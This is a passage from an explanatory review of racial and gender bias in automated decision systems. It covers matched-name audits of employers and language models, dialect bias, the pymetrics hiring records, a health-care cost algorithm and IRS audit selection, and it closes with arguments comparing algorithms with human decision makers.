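An earlier version of the paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), gives callback rates of 10.08% for white names and 6.70% for Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the white rate from 8.8% to more than 11%, but the Black rate only from 6.41% to 6.99%, an increase that could be due to chance.

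Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured callbacks rather than hiring or wages. They also noted that some employers may not notice a name or connect it with race, which would make the measured gap too small. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that changing a name changes more than race applies here too, although a name's callback rate had little relation to how educated the mothers of children with that name tended to be.

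In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a far larger experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for applicants with Black names.

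Kline and colleagues sent each company many applications, so they could also compare companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The gap in contact rates between Black and white applicants varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website, which suggests that screening software did not cause the differences between employers. The gap was much smaller at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, so how a company organises its recruiting may matter a good deal.

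### From employers to models

Sending matched applications to a language model is much easier than sending them to employers, since researchers don't have to invent phone numbers or wait a month for replies. In an early and widely reported test, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) examined three embedding models, a different kind of software from today's chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A search tool can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description.

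Wilson and Caliskan put 120 names on more than 500 real résumés in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in only 11.1%, and Black men did worst. But names that are common in the training text may score differently from rare ones, regardless of race. When Wilson and Caliskan changed how they matched Black and white names on frequency, the race favoured in most tests could also change. The 85.1% is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of racial bias, and it is weak evidence about models that follow instructions and give an answer.

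Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models of that second kind, from eight developers. They started with 6,006 real job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, giving 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, showing it one candidate at a time.

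| Model | Gap in "yes" answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 in favour of Black names |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 in favour of Black names |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 in favour of Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 in favour of Black names |
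| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.40 in favour of Black names |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap |

In the top row, GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The measure is the difference, 510, as a share of all 24,024 pairs, or 2.12%. This makes the model about as biased as large American employers, for which the main estimate from Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues say the model's gap exceeds the human gap, but they give the human gap as 1.6 points.

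None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. The Grok and Gemini results are weak, since neither remains significant after correction for testing fourteen models at once. The results for sex follow the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models with results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models. A single model from 2023 is limited evidence for that claim, though it is striking that none of the thirteen later models showed a pro-white gap. Llama-3.1-8B's preference for Black names was larger than the average human preference for white ones. An employer who acted on it would still be treating applicants differently because of race, which US law forbids whichever race is favored.

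### How to tell a fair model from a blunt test

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether a pattern Martin Lukk had found in charitable aid also appeared in hiring, and found almost nothing. Lukk's models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of those claimants when they ranked appeals side by side. If the same thing happened in hiring, differences in how researchers put the question might explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

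Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They attached 40 names to twelve basic applications each for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, decided yes or no, or ranked four at a time. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's, which gave 36 contrasts. About two of these would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no model had any bias, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence, and none of the 36 contrasts was significant after it.

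A null result like this could mean that the models treat the groups alike, or that the test is not sensitive enough to detect a difference. As one check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the medical rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Its estimates for gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 were roughly right but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The test can therefore detect a moderate bias but could miss a slight one.

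Vohra and Ravikiran also calculated equivalence bounds. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out any gap larger than a margin fixed beforehand. For rankings, they used a margin of 0.067 of a place in a ranking of four, taken from Lukk's study. After they collected more data, the difference between Black and white names in hiring was 0.008 of a place, and the data ruled out anything above 0.052. The test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 of a place for loans and 0.232 for medical care, so a penalty of the size Lukk found could still exist in those two areas.

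This null result is much stronger than a finding of "no significant difference", but it has two weaknesses. The margin comes from a study of charity, and nobody has shown that a smaller gap would be harmless in hiring. Twelve applications per field is also very few. But for yes-or-no hiring decisions, the 95% interval for the gap between Black and white names stayed within half a percentage point of zero, so a gap like the 2.1 points among human employers would have been obvious.

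The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran's models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, and the difference was positive for four of the five models. It did not meet their corrected threshold for statistical significance, but it was in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results. A small preference for Black names in some models, and none in others, would fit both studies.

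### When the model can see that it is a test

Vohra and Ravikiran examined whether models recognize a test when they receive the same résumé four times under four names, as a person probably would. They showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. The models described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias when the question was open, and all of them when it was multiple choice.

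The models had also ranked the four candidates equal in every transparent set. They did the same when the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those sets fairness tests just as often, so the ties don't show that the models recognised the test and hid their preferences. A tie is a reasonable answer when the applications are otherwise identical and ties are allowed. The transparent sets therefore don't show how the models would treat race when applications differ in other ways.

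For this reason the ranking results come from disguised sets, in which four applications of different quality carry names of different races. Across many sets, each race appears equally often with strong and weak applications, so nobody could recognise the test from one request. Whether the models identified these sets as fairness tests depended heavily on how Vohra and Ravikiran asked. When given a multiple-choice question, the models called 70% of the disguised sets fairness tests, but they also chose that answer for 74% of sets with no racial contrast. When asked an open question, they mentioned fairness for 2% of the disguised sets and for none of the single applications.

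The multiple-choice format apparently prompted the models to answer that they were being tested. Open questions may miss suspicions that a model does not report, so the true figure could be between the two. Either way, test recognition is a poor explanation for Gao and colleagues' results, because the models in their study received only one candidate at a time.

### Names and dialect

Dialect, like a name, can signal race. African American English has its own consistent grammar. For example, "she be working" means that she works regularly. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how language models respond to this dialect by adapting a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English and asked what the writer was like. The models were more likely to associate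 the writers of the African American English tweets with words such as "dirty" and "lazy", according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026).

The same models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that the contrast was especially strong in newer models, such as GPT-4, that developers had trained on human judgements of good and bad answers. That training seems to have taught the models how to talk about Black people without changing how they responded to a dialect many Black people speak.

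Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found the same split in 19 models from nine organisations. In one experiment, Törnberg put different names into 211 short biographies and asked the models 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. Every model labelled people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But 18 of the 19 models labelled them self-disciplined less often, by 6 points on average. Eighteen also labelled them aggressive more often, but that gap was only about 1 point and was statistically significant in only one model.

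The other experiment changed a text's dialect but kept its content the same. All 19 models rated the writer of a self-introduction as hireable less often when the text was in African American English. The difference averaged 30.5 percentage points and was statistically significant in 14 models. Sixteen models also rated the writer as less intelligent.

The two experiments used different texts, so these numbers do not show that dialect matters ten times as much as a name. The dialect result also rests on only 15 pairs of self-introductions, which Törnberg rewrote using a list of dialect features, and real writers may use fewer of those features. Some of the judgements can also be explained without prejudice. The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone, which many people understand to mean standard English. That explanation does not apply to intelligence, and it applies to hireability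 only if the job requires formal writing, but Törnberg did not specify a job in the question.

Few people write a CV in dialect, so the problem is more likely to arise with software that scores chat messages, written answers or transcripts of recorded interviews. Swapping the names on the transcripts would not reveal the problem. In US law, using such software would be closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

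Language models can show more bias against African American English when they compare it directly with standard English. Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, and standard English versions with the same meaning, on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models gave African American English harsher ratings when they rated each tweet alone, and the difference generally grew when they rated the two versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, it grew by about half. In further versions of the Llama model, though, side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase the bias.

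This looks like the opposite of Vohra and Ravikiran's result, where showing candidates together produced only ties. The results probably differ because their transparent sets contained identical text, so the model could compare only the names, while texts in two dialects always differ. A recruiter who asks a model to rank written answers is also giving it different texts to compare, but the evidence for this situation so far comes from tweets, not applicants.

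### Why the results differ

Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to detect. Anyone can test whether a model prefers Emily to Lakisha, and journalists have done so. Dialect takes more work to test, and hardly anyone checks whether a model rates Lakisha as self-disciplined. If training targeted the well-known name test, one would expect the pattern Törnberg found, with the gap reversed for names and hiring but older stereotypes intact everywhere else. Gao and colleagues also attribute the reversal they found to changes in training.

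The explanation fits the pattern well but is still an inference from the outputs. Neither study tested it directly by comparing the same model before and after the training in question. The studies also disagree in places. Törnberg found that all 19 models favoured Black names on hireability, whereas four of Gao and colleagues' later models showed no clear preference in a task much closer to real screening.

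Some of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a place. This was at least as large as any effect of race or sex they could measure, though they could not tell from the data which was larger. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but this was because a fault in how they assigned names had put Black names on weaker applications. After they fixed the fault, the difference shrank to 0.01.

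Whom a model favours can also depend on what it is asked to do. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from adjectives and job phrases Keita and colleagues had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But with the wording held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised DeepSeek's estimate by 1.5% when it was prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter. In Gao and colleagues' test, a DeepSeek model had favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. The two DeepSeek versions may differ, but a model could plausibly invite more women to interview and also suggest paying them less.

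Race had no such consistent effect on salary. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama. Asian versions tended to get the highest estimates and white and Native American versions the lowest. This ranking is also hard to interpret because the models could identify the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but recognised the white ones as white in only 8% of cases. Keita and colleagues point out that the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signals membership of a minority, rather than which minority it is.

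### From one prompt to a working system

All these tests differ from an employer's real system. Gao and colleagues gave their models the company, job title, place and date, without a full job description, and allowed a one-word answer with no visible or hidden reasoning. Keita and colleagues report that when Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic context to a hiring prompt, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Reasoning may reduce such differences. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before answering, the small advantage for Black names nearly vanished.

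The effect of a score gap also depends on what share of applicants the employer interviews. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, but the favoured group's average is a twentieth of a standard deviation higher, about the size of the rating difference that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. If the employer interviews the top half of applicants, the favoured group gets about 4% more interviews. If it interviews only the top 5%, the favoured group gets about 11% more. Both results would pass the four-fifths rule, and a test that only collected the model's ratings would show neither.

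Kline and colleagues note that when a few companies do most of the discriminating, applicants may be able to avoid them by working elsewhere. That becomes harder if many employers use the same model, because a model that marks an applicant down at one company may also screen them at the next. Narayanan's point that bias is easier to measure in one central system applies here only if someone tests the model as employers use it.

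The employer is in the best position to do that. It could run matched applications with varied names and dialect through the system, using its own prompts, job descriptions and cut-off, and plant a known disparity to check that the test can detect it. This would show only how the system responds to those signals. To find a disparity like the one at the firm by the river, the employer would still have to count whom the system selects.

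## Records of real decisions in hiring, health care and tax audits

The hiring vendor pymetrics let outside researchers count the people its software selected, and researchers have obtained similar records for a widely used health-care score and for US tax audits. All three systems produced racial gaps, even though none used race as an input. In health care and tax, researchers could use the records to trace much of the gap to what the software was built to predict.

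### A hiring vendor that passes on average

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the study.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already doing that job from that of random people in its database. An applicant's score therefore measured how closely their gameplay resembled that of the employer's current staff. The model recommended anyone who scored above 0.5 and did not recommend about 42% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count those applicants as rejected, because the average position drew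 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to reconsider them.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended, all positions pooled** | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| **Impact ratio, pooled** | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| **Positions tested separately** | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| **Share of those positions that fail** | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The pooled ratios are all well above 0.8, and pymetrics's own researchers had earlier published similar results. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position and counted a failure only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For Black applicants, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) failed. After a correction for the number of tests, 82 positions still failed, which is the 10.6% in the table.

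Both sets of figures can be right because the failures were concentrated in positions that received 39,986 applications from Black people, about a quarter of their total. To match the most-selected group in each of those positions, pymetrics would have had to recommend another 11,513 of these applications, or 29%. That shortfall is only about 7% of all applications from Black people. Pymetrics would have failed the pooled test only if its overall recommendation rate for Black applicants had fallen below 46.6%.

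Pooling results across jobs could hide much worse disparities. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. In the pymetrics records, even grouping the jobs by occupation hid the failures in every group except architecture and engineering.

Pymetrics had tried to prevent this by removing group disparities from every model before use. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected. Some models failed anyway, possibly because real applicants differed from the people whose data the company used for its checks, but the records do not establish the cause.

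Only 40% of applicants in the pymetrics data reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the applications affected, because many Black applicants are missing from the data and the analysis excluded positions with too little data. The percentage of positions that fail the four-fifths rule could be too high or too low, because employers chose whether pymetrics could ask about race and applicants chose whether to answer. Many applicants also lived in other countries, where this US rule has no legal force.

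The study also did not measure whether the games predict job performance. If they do, that could justify a failing test under US law. The results are therefore a good reason to investigate the 82 positions, but they do not prove that those positions involved violations.

### Rejection by every employer

The vendor stored each person's gameplay and reused it for any application in the next 330 days, so a second employer could judge an applicant on the same evidence as the first. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, so rejection by one guaranteed rejection by the other. Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture".

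Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every application had an independent 42% chance of failing, only about 3% of people would fail all four times, and about 2 in 10,000 would fail all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that took account of each position's actual rejection rate. However many applications people had made, more of them were rejected everywhere than this baseline predicted.

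Some of that excess would occur without a shared vendor, because a person with weak skills would also do badly with ten independent recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections did look independent in the matched-application experiment by Kline and colleagues. But that experiment used invented applicants designed to be about equally appealing, which removes the differences in ability that would make real rejections correlate. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the vendor from that of ability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, and that this weakens their finding about repeated rejection, though not the one about race.

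At the researchers' request, pymetrics used its software to assess a random sample of applicants for jobs they had never applied for, an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters. Of the 939 people with usable results, the least successful was recommended by 52 of the 495 models. But nobody applies for every job. When the simulated applicants applied only for jobs that had attracted people with similar applications, they needed 25 attempts to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

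The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, has argued that people shut out by a monoculture could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer. Her preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If the first firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's top candidate, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all.

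Hedden and Raghavan give the example of three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person in turn. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C gets no job in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and C gets no job in 12, so the chance is one in three either way. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a whole racial group could be excluded if every firm used the same extremely biased algorithm, but separate algorithms can also exclude a group that none of them ranks last. They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm loses the benefit of many independent judgements, although firms might recover it by combining several algorithms into one.

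Hedden and Raghavan are right that rejecting people does not destroy jobs. Their one-in-three result, though, assumes that nobody knows anything about the algorithms, but the pymetrics records show that far more positions fail for Black applicants than for white ones. Their example also covers only one round of hiring. If the same people are rejected in every round, unemployment becomes concentrated among them. Research that Bommasani and colleagues cite links long unemployment to worse health and fewer interviews later. The pymetrics records cannot show whether the same people were rejected round after round, since most applicants applied through pymetrics only once.

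### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

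The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

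The maker had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference in cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive.

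The score would have passed an audit of its calibration against costs, but it was badly miscalibrated for illness. COMPAS has a similar problem because arrests stand in for crimes. Researchers could measure illness itself from the hospital's records, but they could not measure crimes committed from the Florida court records.

To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure is more useful as a measure of the bias than as a forecast, because the simulation used illnesses that no model could have known in advance and did not move up sick white patients who had also missed the cut-off.

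A more practical test was to train new models on the same kind of data, still excluding race, and change only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
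| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. Doctors who reviewed the original scores made much less difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% that Obermeyer and colleagues expected from the scores alone.

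Cost was a defensible label, because the programmes exist partly to save money and insurers already have reliable records of what they spend. The number of illnesses is also an imperfect label, since hospitals want to know who would benefit most from the extra help. Health systems assume that the sickest patients would, but the study did not test this.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The company and the researchers then began working on a better version. The 84% comes from a test on stored data, so it does not show how many hospitals adopted a new label or whether more Black patients got help. Repairing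 one product would also have left others unchanged. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms of this type in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### Inferring race from tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on taxpayers' race. To look for a racial gap in its audits, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues had to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, 2024). They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and records of some 780,000 audits.

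Their estimates of race used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose that 12% of taxpayers are Black. One taxpayer has a first name that is three times as common among Black people as among others, a surname that is twice as common, and an address in an area where Black people are four times as likely as others to live. Multiplying the initial odds of 12 to 88 by 24 (3 × 2 × 4) gives odds of about 3.3 to 1 that this taxpayer is Black, or a probability of 77%. The calculation assumes the three clues are independent within each group, which is probably not quite true.

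Elzayn and colleagues estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. One method gives a taxpayer with a 77% estimated probability of being Black a weight of 0.77 in the Black audit rate and 0.23 in the non-Black rate. It underestimates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others with the same estimated probability. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises and compares the two ends of the line. It overestimates the gap if people with distinctively Black names and addresses face more audits whatever their race, for example because they are poorer. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found both patterns, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

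The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower figure corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Results for several other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

### How the choice of target changed who was audited

In the main breakdown by Elzayn and colleagues, over two-thirds of the racial gap in audit rates came from differences among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment through the tax system to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants, and the difference persisted among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more than most people.

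Software chose most of these audits without human review. Its main purpose was to find people who had claimed credits they were not entitled to, often because a child did not meet the rules. To test whether this purpose mattered, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found among people the IRS had not selected. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers that the IRS had carried out for research, then simulated other ways to choose the same number of claimants.

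| How the IRS chooses claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS could not select audits by true amounts, as in two of the rows, because it would have to know the result of every audit beforehand. Those rows still separate the effect of the choice of target from the effect of bad predictions. Pursuing all underreported tax, instead of only overclaimed credits, would reverse the racial gap.

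Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different errors. Auditors found mistakes about children on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. One likely reason is that Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. The largest underpayments come from business owners, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit.

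The target explains only part of the gap. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap is about 2 points. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For instance, when Black taxpayers claim a child, the child's birth record is more likely to lack the father's details, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that the child qualifies.

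Cost was one practical reason for the old target. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with about $23 for other claimants, almost all of whom are audited by post. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the new target would raise the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold but bring in far more than the extra cost. With a fixed number of trained staff, the IRS would have to do fewer audits. The emphasis on the credit dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted more enforcement in return for Republican support for the credit's funding. But Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underreporting.

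### What the tax authority did

An early version of the study appeared in January 2023. That May, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told senators that the agency's initial findings also pointed to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers (WRVO, 2023). In September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer mail audits of refundable credits and said it had already changed how its risk score used information about where children live.

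The number of new audits focused on the credit then fell by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA). Such a cut spares many people an audit but does not necessarily make selection more equal. If the IRS halved its audits of every group, the rates in the table would fall from 3.00% and 1.04% to 1.50% and 0.52%. The gap would shrink from about 2 points to 1, but a Black claimant would still be almost three times as likely to be audited.

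The IRS has been slower to make audit selection itself more equal. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned trials of two others, including one for business expenses. When TIGTA reported in May 2025, there were no published results on race for any of the three, and the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

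GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, describes another problem with how the IRS judges the success of its audits. The agency tries to avoid audits that produce no change in what a taxpayer owes. When someone does not answer its letters, it records the audit as having produced a change, whether or not the person broke any rule. IRS researchers found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it could keep selecting people who do not answer letters, much as patrol software can keep sending officers to the same streets. GAO recommended separate statistics for these cases, and the IRS agreed. In January 2025, GAO still listed that recommendation and five others as open.

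Expensive audits have since become harder for the IRS to carry out. The agency lost thousands of staff, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency's improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. That rise may increase pressure to audit the people who claim these credits. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) found that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers. None of these figures is broken down by race, so they do not show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

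### Why a gap does not show its own cause

The three sets of records differ most in what they contain about people whom the system passed over.

| | Hiring | Health care | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of data on race** | Applicants' own answers, for 40% of them | Hospital records | Estimates from names and neighbourhoods |
| **Outcomes for people not selected** | None | Later costs and illnesses | Results of random audits |
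| **Did researchers test another target?** | No | Yes | Yes |

Any of four explanations could account for a failing impact ratio for Black applicants at one of the 82 pymetrics positions that had one. The employees whose gameplay trained the model may have been mostly white and may have shared habits unrelated to the job. The games may favor people who have played a lot of similar ones. The position's Black applicants may have had less relevant experience than its white applicants. Or the games may measure something the job requires. These explanations call for different responses, from retraining the model to leaving it alone.

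An employer could narrow the explanations by hiring a small random sample of people the software would reject and comparing their later performance with that of people it recommends. The IRS does much the same with its research audits. Hospitals have an easier task because patients keep adding to their medical records whether or not they get a place in the programme.

Testing a different prediction target shows how much of a gap comes from the choice of target. It does not explain why hospitals spend less on equally sick Black patients, or why birth records lack fathers' names. It also does not determine which people an analyst should compare. Obermeyer and colleagues found almost no racial gap in scores between patients with the same later costs, but a large one between patients with the same illnesses. More data could not have settled which comparison was right, because that depends on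 whether the programme is meant to save money or to treat the sick.

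## Comparisons between algorithms and human decision makers

The studies of hospital scores and tax audits mainly compared one model with another. Defenders of automated decision systems prefer to compare the software with the doctors, recruiters and judges who would otherwise decide. A court that stops using a risk score will usually go back to relying on a judge's opinion. If that opinion is more biased than the score, withdrawing the score makes things worse for the people its critics wanted to protect.

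The comparison with human decision makers is the best argument against the critics of algorithms, and the human record gives it some support. Mullainathan describes judges who differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and who individually treat similar cases differently from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. In hiring, large American employers favoured white names, while none of the newer language models that Gao and colleagues tested clearly did.

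### Whether bias is easier to find in code

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that software can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects a Black applicant can offer a plausible reason, and may sincerely believe it. When people build a model, they choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training data. If the law makes firms keep records of those choices, an investigator can change them one at a time and measure how much of a racial gap each one accounts for. An investigator can't rerun a person's past decisions in this way. Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same with a model when they changed the outcome it predicted from cost to illness.

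*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) applies this idea to American disparate impact law. Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms make the law easier to enforce, whereas most legal scholars think they make it harder. The paper's argument relies on three properties of algorithms. Consistency means that a model applies the same criteria to everyone, so a statistical pattern reflects one process rather than people's changing moods. Replicability means that a plaintiff's expert can rerun the model with an input removed. Flatness means that a model has no intertwined motives and office culture to separate out.

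Algorithms can be easier to challenge under disparate impact law than human decision makers. Plaintiffs must identify a particular employment practice that causes the disparity. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), the Supreme Court blocked a class action for about 1.5 million women because Wal-Mart had left decisions to individual managers, and the women had not shown that the managers used their discretion in a common way. A screening model is much easier to identify as a single practice. Plaintiffs can also propose a less discriminatory version of the model and test it, which they cannot do with a manager's intuition. Kim and Eisler answer the complaint that models are black boxes by arguing that human minds are too, and that this is why disparate impact law is based on results.

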